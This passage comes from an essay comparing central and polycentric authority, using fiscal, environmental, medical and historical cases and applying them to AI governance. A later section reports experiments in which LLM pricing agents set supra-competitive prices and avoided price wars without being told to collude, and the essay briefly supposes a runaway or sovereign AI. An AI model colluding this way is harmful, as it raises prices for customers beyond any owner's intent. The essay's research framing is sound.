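Brennan and Buchanan's analysis also gives a reason to doubt that competition will produce safety. Suppose moving is free, and some service protects everyone in the country whether or not they pay for it. Anyone taxed for the service would move to a district that didn't charge for it, so in equilibrium no district provides it. Stopping a runaway AI agent is a service of this kind. Brennan and Buchanan reply that a wasteful central government might be even worse than having no service. Yet they also assign external defence and the enforcement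 of rights and contracts to the central government, with limited power to tax, and they rely on it to keep internal borders open, which competition between districts requires.

### Did competition restrain governments?

Brennan and Buchanan predicted that government would take up less of the economy, other things being equal, where taxing and spending were more decentralised. *New Evidence on Fiscal Decentralization and the Size of Government* (2005) tested this with data from 18 wealthy countries. Decentralised taxation went with a smaller public sector, but decentralised spending went with a larger one. Jonathan Rodden's *Reviving Leviathan* (2003) explains that the source of the money should matter because competition can restrain local governments that set their own taxes, particularly on things that can move, but puts little pressure on those that rely on grants.

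A smaller government isn't necessarily a better one. The reduction in the 18 countries seems to have come from lower social security payments, and the spending that was cut may have been waste or support that people needed. Well-meaning governments would also cut taxes if they feared losing taxpayers, so low taxes alone can't show that competition has restrained a Leviathan.

Marius Brülhart and Mario Jametti (2008), in *Does Tax Competition Tame the Leviathan?*, found a way to tell the two apart. Swiss towns tax the same incomes as their cantons. When a town raises its tax rate, it drives away some of the canton's revenue as well as its own, and a small town bears little of the canton's loss. If this effect is strong, small towns with well-meaning governments will set taxes too high. If taxes nevertheless fall as towns get smaller wherever officials are freer to please themselves, competition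 must be restraining those officials, to the benefit of residents.

Brülhart and Jametti collected tax rates from up to 130 towns in five years between 1985 and 2001. In 38 of the towns, citizens set taxes by a show of hands at a meeting. Another 36 had compulsory referendums on large fiscal decisions, and elected officials largely controlled taxes in the other 56. In the version they published in 2019, they report that, as predicted, greater fragmentation went with higher taxes in towns with pure direct democracy and moderated taxes in towns that delegated some of the decisions.

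This is probably the best evidence for Brennan and Buchanan's claim, but it has weak points. In the main 2008 results, the rise in taxes among the more democratic towns was small enough to be due to chance. The link between lower taxes and happier residents rests partly on simulations. The towns' institutions weren't assigned at random, although they had barely changed in decades. All the towns were in a rich country with honest courts and frequent referendums.

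Evidence from poorer countries is more divided. Two studies that Agrawal and colleagues review found less corruption in more decentralised countries, while another, covering 80 countries, found more bribery where government was more fragmented. Such comparisons can't easily separate the effect of decentralisation from other differences between countries. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that later research has dampened the optimism about decentralisation that was common in the 1990s.

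The "race to the bottom", in which governments weaken their rules to attract business, has also been hard to find in some places. Oates reports that several studies looked for lower spending on pollution control or a dirtier environment after the Reagan administration handed some environmental powers to American states in the 1980s, and found neither. But he also cites research showing that some American welfare recipients moved to states with higher payments, and that states paid less as a result. Competition seems to do more damage when a generous rule attracts people who cost the government money than when a strict rule protects the voters who chose it. AI safety rules could fall into either group, depending on whether the people at risk live where the rules apply.

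### Who enforces the constitution?

Everything so far assumes that the authorities will obey the constitution. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in the 1990s that getting them to obey is the central difficulty, because a government strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to take it. Adding another authority to police the first doesn't solve the problem, because the new authority would need policing too. A constitution therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that those in power must find it in their own interest to obey it.

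A simplified version of his model, with invented numbers, shows how that could work. In each round, a ruler tries to take 3 units from one of two groups, picked at random. A group that resists loses 1 unit by doing so, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. The group that isn't under attack would rather save its unit, so the ruler can rob the groups one at a time, and each loses an average of 1.5 units per round. If the groups reliably defend each other, the ruler stops trying.

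Let *p* be the chance that there is another round. A group gains by helping the other if 1.5*p*/(1 − *p*) is more than 1, that is, if *p* is above 0.4. But the ruler can offer the bystanders 1 of the 3 stolen units to stay out. If they help anyway, they lose 2 units now and save only 1 per round later, so they gain by helping only if *p* is above two thirds.

The groups must also recognise the same act as an attack. In Weingast's account, a written constitution is mainly useful because it sets limits clear enough that each group can expect the other to react when the ruler breaks them. The designers of agent markets might therefore keep some of the triggers for agents secret, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest, but they should publish the limits on whoever runs the market. Otherwise the firms that trade there could not tell when to leave together.

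None of this works against a ruler who would win even if both groups resisted. A sovereign AI could be such a ruler, and so could a government that no longer needed people to staff its army and offices. The separate authorities in a polycentric system restrain one another only while each can still do something the others want to avoid.

### Copies, and people without agents

Buchanan and Tullock assume a group with a fixed number of members, each with their own interests. That assumption fails for software agents because one firm can run many of them. Suppose 100 firms have one agent each, every agent has a vote, and a third of the votes can pass a rule. If one firm increases its agents to 50, it can pass rules alone. If the threshold is 80%, the firm needs 396 agents to pass a rule alone but only 25 to block one. A higher threshold therefore makes it harder for one firm to impose rules on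 the others but easier for it to block theirs.

Extra copies also defeat the purpose of requiring consent, which is to protect the interests of each person who must agree, because a copy adds no new interests to protect. Counting principals instead of agents would solve this wherever someone can check identities, but the group would still have to decide whether a firm that serves a million customers should count the same as a single person.

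In the model, each participant bears a cost of deciding, and AI may lower it for people with capable agents but not for others. A firm whose agent bargains with little effort would want a threshold of 80, where its total cost is 20. Someone still bargaining by hand would face a cost of 132 at that threshold and would prefer a threshold of 33. Both know whether they have a capable agent before they choose the rule, so they lack the uncertainty that was supposed to make them agree.

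Exit may not help these people much either. Agrawal and colleagues note that decentralisation can favour the wealthy in rich countries, because they can move more easily, while in poorer countries the wealthy may have more sway over local politics. In Anthropic's market, most people who got worse deals because their agents were weaker never noticed, so they had little reason to leave.

AI agents, by contrast, can move almost instantly. A firm that dislikes one country's safety rules might run its agents from another within the hour and keep dealing with the same customers. In Tiebout's model, residents who left a town took their taxes with them and stopped living with the town's decisions. When a firm moves its AI agents, the people who bear the risk don't move with them.

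## Where has central authority done better, and where worse?

Governments along a river can also pass risks to outsiders by letting sewage into the water just upstream of a border. Economists have measured this, and their results are some of the best evidence for central authority. But "central" can mean several different arrangements, and people often cite the success of one as a reason to adopt another.

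- A **central rule** is a single requirement for everyone, such as a national limit on sewage. Local bodies may still enforce it.
- A **central market or registry** is one place where everyone trades or keeps records, such as a national list of kidney patients. Whoever runs it may have no other powers.
- A **central ruler** is a sovereign system, with the final say over everyone in its domain.

A country can have a national sewage limit and a national list of kidney patients without having a central ruler.

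### Sewage at the county line

Brazil is a good place to study pollution spillovers because it often redraws its county borders. It had 3,991 counties in 1980 and 5,507 in 2000. When a county splits, a stretch of river that was in the middle of it may end up near a border. Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, compared water quality at the same monitoring stations as the borders around them moved. They measured biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen that microbes use to break down sewage and other waste.

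A mayor who cares only about local voters has little reason to keep waste out of a river just before it flows into the next jurisdiction. Pollution rose by 1.5–3% for each kilometre closer to the downstream border, and each extra border between two monitoring stations added about 3%. Splitting a jurisdiction typically adds one border and cuts the distance to the nearest downstream border from 6 km to 3 km. Together these changes raise pollution by about 9%, which brings the average station close to the level that makes water unfit for recreation.

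Counties affect the river mainly by deciding where people may settle. Nighttime satellite images show lights increasing slightly more along the downstream stretches after a split, as expected if counties allowed more building there. Pollution from soil erosion, which a county can't easily control, shows no clear pattern at borders. That makes it more likely that local politics caused the rise in sewage.

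Federal and state standards applied to all these counties but didn't stop the spillover, because the counties still controlled zoning and much of the enforcement. Brazil now encourages river basin committees, in which officials from every level of government bargain with water users and civic groups. Where a committee was at work, pollution rose by 0.3% per kilometre towards the border, compared with 2.1% elsewhere. But only 339 of the 5,989 readings came from places with a committee, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

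An American study comes closer to comparing central with local enforcement. The Clean Water Act lets states take over enforcement from the federal government. Hilary Sigman's *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies* (2005) found that free-riding by states that did so made water quality 4% worse. Lipscomb and Mobarak report her estimate of the downstream cost as $17 million a year. That is very little for a country the size of the United States, so even small savings from local enforcement could outweigh it.

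The damage extends beyond rivers. In *Local Environmental Quality and Inter-jurisdictional Spillovers*, Hatfield and Kosec found dirtier air in American metropolitan areas with more local governments, and estimated that the extra pollution lowered house values by at least 3%. This counts against the system of many local governments that Vincent Ostrom and his co-authors defended in 1961, though they granted that some problems might need a decision for the whole area.

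China has merged townships, the reverse of what happened in Brazil. *The Environmental and Economic Consequences of Internalizing Border Spillovers*, from EPIC, an energy research institute at the University of Chicago, describes a study of more than 3,000 of these mergers between 2002 and 2008. When a merger moved a polluting firm from the edge of a township to the middle, the firm received lower subsidies and paid more tax. It then polluted less and became less productive, while land prices near the old border rose.

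### More districts, fewer trees

Rival authorities can do harm by competing, as they did in Indonesia. After President Suharto's rule ended in 1998, the country handed many powers to its districts. The number of districts on the main forest islands grew from 189 in 2000 to 312 in 2008. The district forest office issues transport permits for logs and checks them at the sawmill gate, so illegal loggers need its cooperation. By one estimate, 60–80% of the country's logging was illegal.

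Burgess, Hansen and colleagues (2012), in *The Political Economy of Deforestation in the Tropics*, used satellite images to measure how much forest each province lost every year. One extra district raised a province's rate of deforestation by 3.85% immediately and by 8.2% after three years. It also lowered local wood prices by 3.3%. Deforestation rose even in zones where all logging was illegal, so changes in legal quotas can't fully explain the increase.

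The study treats the districts as rival sellers of logging permits, with a bribe as the price of an illegal permit. Suppose that loggers in a province would cut 120,000 trees if permits were free. In the simplest version of the model, a single district would sell permits for 60,000 trees, because selling more would lower the price enough to reduce its total bribes. Two districts would together sell permits for 80,000, and five would sell permits for 100,000, because each ignores how its own sales lower the price the others receive.

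The single district in this model protects more trees, but only because, like a cartel, it wants a higher price, and people who buy wood pay more. A central authority can therefore do better on one measure without being more honest or public-spirited than the local ones.

The result also depends on a logger needing permission from only one district. Burgess and colleagues point out that if loggers had to pay a bribe in every district their trucks crossed, more districts could mean less logging. The effect of adding AI regulators likewise depends on whose approval a developer needs. More regulators give it more chances to find a lenient one if a single country's approval lets it serve the whole world, but they add to the approvals it must obtain if it needs one wherever its agents operate.

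### How large does a pool need to be?

Some services improve with size even when nobody is shifting burdens onto others. In kidney exchange, two patients whose bodies would reject their own willing donors' kidneys may be able to swap donors. A hospital with four patient–donor pairs has six potential swaps, so ten such hospitals working separately have 60. If they pool all 40 pairs, there are 780. If 2% of swaps are medically possible, the separate hospitals would have about one workable swap between them and the pool would have about sixteen, though some would involve the same patients.

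American hospitals carry out about 800 kidney exchange transplants a year. Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019), in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, found that 62% of them involve patients and donors from a single hospital. Hospitals often give a widely compatible kidney to a patient who could have accepted many others, when it might have gone to someone with few options. The study estimates that arranging exchanges at an efficient scale would add at least 200 transplants a year, and probably closer to 500. By the estimate it uses, each transplant is worth more than a million dollars, mostly in longer and healthier life.

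Hospitals stay out of the national platforms partly because they bear most of the cost of joining and receive only some of the benefit. The platforms also base a hospital's reward on the chance of finding a match for its own patient, not on the several transplants that an easily matched donor may make possible elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues propose awarding points for the number of extra transplants each submission makes possible, combined with subsidies or a requirement to take part.

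They don't recommend a national monopoly, because the country has enough patients for two or three platforms to work at close to the efficient scale, and forcing every hospital onto the same one would bring no further gain. These figures come from a model fitted to the largest platform's data, since nobody has tried the reform. But they show why evidence for a large pool isn't necessarily evidence for a single one. Shared registers of fraudulent AI agents might work the same way, with the first few large ones providing most of the benefit.

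### Thirteen states and one army

A pool can also fail because nobody will pay for it. Under the Articles of Confederation, ratified in 1781, Congress could ask the American states for money but could not tax. Suppose each dollar spent on common defence was worth three dollars to the union, spread equally over thirteen states. A state that paid a dollar would get back about 23 cents. *Marginal Cost Sharing and the Articles of Confederation* (Dougherty and Cain, 1997) uses a simple analysis of this kind to show why rational states wouldn't share costs as the Articles intended.

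*The History of State Compliance* (Dougherty 2009) quotes the Connecticut politician Oliver Ellsworth, who said that after the war some states did nothing about Congress's requests for money. Others paid at first, then stopped when they found that they "were left to bear the whole burden". This is how the conditional promises that Elinor Ostrom described break down. The states could see who wasn't paying, but Congress had no usable penalty for nonpayment.

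Poverty doesn't fully explain the shortfall. In *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion*, Cain and Dougherty (1999) studied the uprising of 1786–87 in Massachusetts and concluded that the states had enough resources to fund a national army. *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2016) looked at Congress's earlier requests for troops and found that states mostly contributed when the army was protecting their own interests.

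Some refusals look more like disputes about fairness. Macmillan's *The Requisition of 1785 and Shays's Rebellion, 1786–1787* describes how the legislatures of New Jersey and Connecticut voted to ignore a request from Congress. Neither state had a major port where it could collect import duties, and both were already taxing their farmers heavily to pay off war debts.

Congress had tried to get its own income by asking in February 1781 for the power to collect import duties, but the request failed in December 1782, according to *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024) from CSAC, a centre for constitutional history in Wisconsin. The change needed the consent of all thirteen states, and Rhode Island refused. A second attempt in 1783 also failed. Buchanan and Tullock expected such holdouts wherever a rule requires unanimity.

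*The Articles of Confederation Shows the Need for Direct Taxation?* argues that Congress's trouble raising money was a benefit of the system. Anyone who fears, as Brennan and Buchanan did, that a government will tax as much as it can has reason to like a system in which the states can refuse to pay. That argument is less persuasive during a war, when an unpaid army may lose. No clean comparison can settle the matter, because the same states didn't fight the same war with a national tax.

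The Constitution of 1787 gave Congress the power to tax, but it also kept the states and added federal courts, which limited what Congress could do. The failure of the Articles of Confederation is therefore good evidence for compulsory contributions to a common purpose, but poor evidence for a central ruler.

### The last cases of smallpox

To eradicate a disease, every country must eliminate it. If smallpox had survived in a single country, travellers could have carried it back to the others. The disease was still endemic in about 30 countries when the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign in 1967. The last person to catch it naturally was infected in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared it eradicated in 1980.

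The smallpox eradication campaign had a shared goal, vaccine standards and a reporting system, all set centrally. But the WHO couldn't order any government to take part, and national health services employed most of the people who did the work. The United States and the Soviet Union both gave substantial help during the Cold War.

Smallpox programs everywhere began with much the same plan, to vaccinate at least 80% of the population. In eastern Nigeria in late 1966, a team led by the American doctor William Foege didn't have enough vaccine for that. The team asked missionaries with two-way radios to report cases, vaccinated the people around each one, and tried to guess where the disease would go next. Transmission stopped even though fewer than half the people in the region were vaccinated.

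The WHO made this approach central to the campaign, and local workers kept changing it. In India they went from house to house with a picture of a child with smallpox and offered cash to people who reported a case. If the WHO had insisted on its original plan, the campaign might have taken much longer or failed.

The WHO's campaign to eradicate malaria failed. The WHO began it in 1955, relied heavily on spraying houses with DDT, and gave up on worldwide eradication as a near-term goal in 1969. Smallpox was an easier target because it had no animal host, most victims had an obvious rash, and one vaccination protected people for years. Its eradication shows that a global goal of this kind is achievable without a world ruler, but these traits of the disease may explain much of the success.

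A rich country could also be the weakest link in eradicating smallpox. In 1978 the virus apparently escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer. Laboratories around the world later destroyed or gave up their stocks, and only two, one American and one Russian, now officially hold the virus.

### Forests that governments took over

In other cases governments took control of a resource and made things worse. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* describes how governments in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India nationalised forests that villagers had managed. They hired too few foresters to guard the forests and paid them so little that some took bribes. The villagers had lost the right to keep others out, so forests with a limited set of users became open to almost anyone. Ostrom reports similar problems in inshore fisheries after national agencies claimed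 control of all coastal waters.

Indonesia's forestry law of 1967 centralised control by giving the national government the exclusive right to exploit 143 million hectares, about three-quarters of the country. As Burgess and colleagues recount, the forestry ministry then awarded most of the logging concessions to a small group of companies with close links to the regime's leaders. These concessions covered about 69 million hectares. The damage that extra districts did after 2001 doesn't show that control from the capital had been better, because the satellite data start in 2001 and compare provinces that had more districts with provinces that had fewer.

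The nationalised forests are weaker evidence than the Brazilian rivers. Growing populations and higher timber prices may have caused some of the losses, and their effects can rarely be separated from those of the change in ownership. The cases still suggest that a government can abolish local rules much faster than it can replace them, since often nobody was enforcing any rules in forests that were officially under central control.

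### A quota that couldn't bend

China's government in the late 1950s could enforce its rules. It controlled the production, distribution and consumption of food, and had banned private grain stores and private trade. Between 1959 and 1961, 16.5 to 45 million people died in the deadliest famine in history.

During China's Great Famine, the countryside as a whole had enough food to keep its people alive. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) calculate in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961* that rural areas had about 2,329 calories per person per day left after the government took its share of the 1959 harvest. That is almost three times the 804 that a population with many children and old people needed to survive. Yet death rates were higher in provinces that grew more grain per person.

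Their proposed explanation begins with the quotas. The government set in advance how much grain each region had to hand over, using harvest figures that were often two or more years old. It aimed to take whatever a region didn't need, so productive regions gave up a larger share. The paper illustrates the effect with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food. In the example, a bad year has a 20% chance of occurring and shrinks every harvest by a fifth.

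| Tons of food | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Taken or given by the government | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

Even the bad harvest yields 336 tons, and the whole country needs only 300. But Region A, which grew the most, ends up with too little to live on. If the government had set the quotas after the harvest, it could have given 112 tons to each region and 112 to the city.

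Meng and colleagues estimate that inflexible quotas of this kind explain 32–43% of the famine's deaths. The estimate is rough, and it compares rigid central quotas with flexible central ones, so it can't show how many people would have died if farmers had kept their own grain or been free to trade it.

The quotas stayed rigid partly because the centre knew so little. About seven leaders made nearly all procurement decisions, and reports reached them slowly through several layers of officials. Officials also lied about the harvest. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) found that local officials competed to exaggerate their grain yields to please Mao Zedong. In other years, officials had hidden part of the harvest to keep it. A fixed quota had some appeal because a lie about one year's harvest couldn't change that year's quota.

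A government today could learn much more. Satellites measured Indonesia's illegal logging without relying on the officials who permitted it, and an AI system could estimate a harvest in a similar way. But the Chinese leaders also rejected a warning that did reach them. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, raised the danger of famine at a meeting in July 1959, and the government set that autumn's quotas without taking it into account. Mao had cut the leadership committee's meetings from twice a week to six a year. The government began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, after a large share of the victims had died. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside.

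### Which features favour the centre?

What people mean by central authority, and what they compare it with, changes from case to case.

| Case | More central arrangement | Less central arrangement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian rivers | Fewer counties along a river | A typical county split | About 9% more pollution after the split |
| Indonesian forests | Fewer districts in a province | One more district | 8.2% more deforestation after three years |
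| Kidney exchange | Two or three national pools | Most exchanges within one hospital | 200–500 fewer transplants a year (estimate) |
| American states | National taxation | Requests to the states | States often didn't pay; no measured comparison |
| Smallpox | Shared goal, standards and reports | None to compare | Eradicated in 1980 |
| Nationalised forests | State ownership | Village management | Often worse under the state; few measurements |
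| China's famine | Rigid central quotas | None; flexible central quotas instead | 32–43% of deaths due to rigidity (estimate) |

A wider authority seems to help when much of the harm from local decisions falls elsewhere, as one would expect from Oates's theorem. It also helps when a service works better at a larger scale, or when one failure anywhere ruins the result for everyone. It tends to do badly when good decisions depend on information that local people get first, and when nobody can make the centre correct its mistakes.

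None of the conditions that favour central authority requires a central ruler. Controlling a spillover takes a rule that an authority outside the locality can enforce, but that authority may need to extend no further than a river basin. Economies of scale require a large market or registry. Eradicating a disease requires nearly everyone to take part, and the WHO achieved that participation without the power to command it.

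Advocates of a sovereign can reply that every government wanted smallpox gone, whereas states in an arms race each have a reason not to cooperate, as the American states did when Congress asked them for money. Persuasion may therefore not be enough. This objection is fair, but it supports a power to compel states only on that one subject, and none of these cases shows whether such a power could stay limited.

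These features can also conflict. If a dangerous AI agent can copy itself across borders, one country that lets it run could defeat every other country's efforts to stop it, which is a reason for central control. But one firm's engineers may be the first to notice the agent, and if a central body dismissed their report, as Mao's circle dismissed Peng's, every country would repeat its mistake. A central mistake does more harm the more a goal depends on every part succeeding.

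The reliability of these patterns depends on how researchers chose the cases. The Brazilian and Indonesian studies are the strongest because they follow many splits over time and check for other explanations. But they measure the effect of adding one border or one district, which is little evidence about replacing 200 governments with one. The other cases are famous because of how they turned out, so they have the same weakness as Ostrom's choice of institutions that had lasted. The failure against malaria shows that similar cases can end differently. In experiments that put one AI agent in charge of a team, researchers can at least vary the arrangement on purpose.

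None of these cases involved an unchecked world authority. Brazilian counties answer to state and federal law, and a hospital that dislikes one kidney platform can use another. China's government came closest to having no check at home, but even it could turn to other countries, and in 1961 it switched from exporting grain to importing it. A world authority that had made the same mistake everywhere would have had nowhere to buy grain.

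## How do many AI agents fail together?

AI agents can all make the same mistake without any authority telling them to. They can also settle on prices or customs that none of their owners chose. Reid and colleagues warn that such failures can arise between agents, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls.

### Prices that nobody agreed on

Economists studied automated collusion before language models could set prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put simple learning programs in charge of competing firms in a simulated market. Each program keeps a table with a score for every price it could charge in every situation it can remember. Usually it charges the price with the highest score, but now and then it tries one at random. After each round it updates the score of the price it charged:

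new score = (1 − *α*) × old score + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best score in the next situation)

Here *α* sets how fast the program learns and *δ* how much it values future profit.

The programs couldn't communicate and nobody told them to collude, but they ended up charging well above the competitive price and somewhat below the monopoly price. If one cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. Calvano and colleagues treat this punishment as the real mark of collusion, since high prices alone might only mean that the programs had failed to find a more profitable price. The programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behavior, which made it doubtful that firms would ever see it in practice.

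Agents built on language models can learn to price above the competitive level without long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave each of two firms an agent built on GPT-4 and ran the market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Each was told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of retaliation or price wars. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. When they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

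Small changes in wording made a large difference to prices. Agents whose instructions repeated that they should protect profitability charged more than agents reminded that a lower price usually sells more. But telling agents to prefer early profits to late ones barely changed the average price, which was 1.685 with the instruction and 1.689 without it. That instruction should weaken collusion, because it gives agents less reason to fear later punishment. Agents with the instruction also wrote about price wars more often than agents without it.

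Fish and colleagues tested whether those written concerns about price wars affected the agents' prices. They rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices, so the written concerns are at least part of the cause of the high prices.

That fear is reasonable given the payoffs. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a four-firm version of the same market. Each firm earns 0.20 per round if all charge the monopoly price and 0.08 if all charge the competitive price. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others keep charging the monopoly price earns 0.34, a gain of 0.14. If the others then charge the competitive price for good, the firm earns 0.12 less in every later round than it would have without the cut. The cut is profitable only if the chance of another round is below about 54%. Cooperation in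 the four-player token game depends on much the same calculation, but in this market customers pay for the cooperation.

Competition law generally requires an agreement, and these agents never made one. Lee also cites some evidence from real markets. In a study of German petrol stations, margins rose where both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not where only one did. That software was not a language model, and the rise in margins doesn't show how it came about.

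### Would different models collude less?

If agents collude because they think alike, making them different should reduce collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* by varying how their agents differed. The agents mostly ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open model.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two far-sighted agents | 22% |
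| One far-sighted, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both far-sighted | 21% |
| Three far-sighted agents | 36% |
| Four far-sighted agents | 11% |
| Five far-sighted agents | 3% |

Collusion weakened when sellers differed in patience or data, and when there were many of them. It did not weaken when their models differed in size, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

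Lee's results are less encouraging. The experiment had models from four companies set prices in markets of four agents, testing every possible line-up of four identical agents, two pairs, or one agent from each company. All-Claude markets captured 79% of the gain available from monopoly pricing, all-Gemini markets 72%, and all-DeepSeek markets 24%. All-GPT markets captured none, but only because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying.

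Mixing models did not by itself reduce collusion. Mixed markets that included Gemini, which opened at the highest price, were more collusive than the single-model markets of the models they combined, while those that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one agent of each model was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek when they shared a market, because the others priced a few cents below it. A regulator who punished the firm that raised its price first would therefore miss the firms that gained most.

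The two studies had conflicting results for four sellers, and their agents differed in too many ways to say why. Lee used each company's cheapest model at its lowest reasoning setting, so stronger models may behave differently. A rule requiring firms to buy from different AI companies could probably lower prices in one market and raise them in another. Penalties for collusion look more promising than variety alone.

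### A preference that no single agent has

Agents can also settle on shared words, formats and customs. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) repeatedly paired 24 agents at random. Each agent in a pair chose a letter from a list, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see their own last five rounds but weren't told they belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole population agreed on one letter by about the fifteenth round.

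Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference for them. A simpler game with only the letters Q and M shows how this happens. Agents running on the model Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first round, which could easily be chance. They chose it 48.7% of the time in their second round and 56.3% in their third.

The difference came from how agents responded to their past interactions. An agent that had played M against Q, then Q against M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q next only 45.1% of the time. This bias makes M slightly more common, so more agents succeed with M and keep using it, until all of them do. Asking a new agent to pick a letter would not reveal the bias.

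*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports a stronger version, in which groups sometimes settled on the word their members had initially disfavoured. The direction of the bias varied by model.

A few stubborn agents can also overturn a convention. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the losing letter. The share of stubborn agents needed to make the rest of the population switch ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Someone trying to change a weak convention might therefore need very few agents.

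Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may just be repeating what they have read about such games. The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that an agent can't know in advance which letter its partners will choose, so it has to adapt as the game unfolds. The dispute matters less for safety than for theory, because tests of individual agents will miss a bias that appears only in groups, whatever its origin. The larger gap in the evidence is that the agents were choosing letters, which is harmless. We don't yet know whether agents would drift in the same way towards, say, an unfair standard for judging loan applications.

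Collective failure is more likely to appear in standard terms of trade. Agents for buyers and sellers might come to treat 60 days as the normal time to pay, which would suit large buyers and strain small suppliers. Baronchelli (2026) points out in *Who governs the swarm?* that nobody authorised the terms that came to prevail, even though the owners authorised each bargain.

### The better deal you never saw

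Even with fair terms, some people will have worse agents. In two of the four parallel markets that Anthropic ran for its employees, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker model. The median price was $12, and the same item sold for $2.68 more when the stronger model was selling and $2.45 less when it was buying. Someone who sold ten things and bought ten through the weaker model would have ended up about $51 worse off than a colleague who had the stronger one.

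Asking an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to whether it sold an item or what price it got, so the instructions people tried did not make up for a weaker model. People did not reliably notice the disadvantage either. Of the 28 people who had the weaker model in one of these markets and the stronger model in the other, 11 preferred their results from the weaker one. Baronchelli observes that they could not see the deals they might have had.

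AI agents can fail together without coordinating. If stronger models cost more, wealthier people will do slightly better in every transaction. Each deal looks acceptable, and the harm becomes visible only when someone compares thousands of them.

Some people won't have an agent to write for them. Baronchelli describes research by Laurito and colleagues in which AI assistants chose between comparable products and papers, some described by people and others by AI. The assistants favoured the AI-written descriptions more than human judges did. A small supplier who writes her own offers could lose orders for that reason alone, and she would have no obvious way to find out why.

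### Half an hour in May 2010

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. US securities and futures regulators traced the crash to an investment fund's program that was selling 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

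Fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and, to avoid holding them for long, resold them, largely to one another. This reselling raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few real buyers had arrived. If each contract it sold had changed hands more than about 11 times within a minute, 9% of the extra trading would have exceeded the original sale, and the program's selling would have kept growing by itself.

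The contracts' price stopped falling when the exchange's computers halted trading for five seconds. Buyers then came back, and the price recovered. Each program had done roughly what its owner designed it to do.

Two pricing programs are enough to produce such a loop. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon booksellers whose programs followed each other's prices for a textbook on flies. One set its price about 27% above the other's, and the other set its price slightly below the first's. Together they raised the price by about 27% every round, which would take a $100 book past $20 million in 52 rounds. The listing reached $23,698,655.93. This was harmless because nobody had to buy the book, whereas trades went through during the flash crash.

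The five-second halt is a point in favour of central authority, since one body could stop everyone at once. It worked because all trading in those contracts passed through one exchange. Agents that bargain by sending messages across the open internet have no such place, and their owners would need to agree on who could call a halt and for how long. But the exchange needed only the power to pause its own market, not the final say over what anyone bought or did.

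### How many opinions are there in a crowd?

Problems spread further when agents all react the same way. Many agents depend on the same few models, which is called model monoculture. Five firms might each have their own agent and their own lawyers, but all five agents could run on one model and share its errors.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made the best-known case that even different companies' models give similar answers. In its leading example, 25 models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time. The answers reportedly fell into two main groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

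In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models and disagreed with the description. They found one dominant answer and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers and the weaver in 13.6%. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

They also objected to how the original study measured similarity. It compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, which are bound to differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, 20–32% would count as alike under the study's cutoff. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this, and nobody has measured how varied people's answers would be. Asking the models for variety made their answers more varied. The evidence for a hivemind is therefore weaker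 than the name suggests, but four in five answers were about rivers, which shows little variety.

Shared mistakes matter more for safety than shared metaphors. If each pair of *n* forecasters has errors with correlation *ρ*, the group is about as informative as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasters. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten honest agents running on the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. As a market, they got 67.6% of questions right, no better than the 70.2% one agent got alone.

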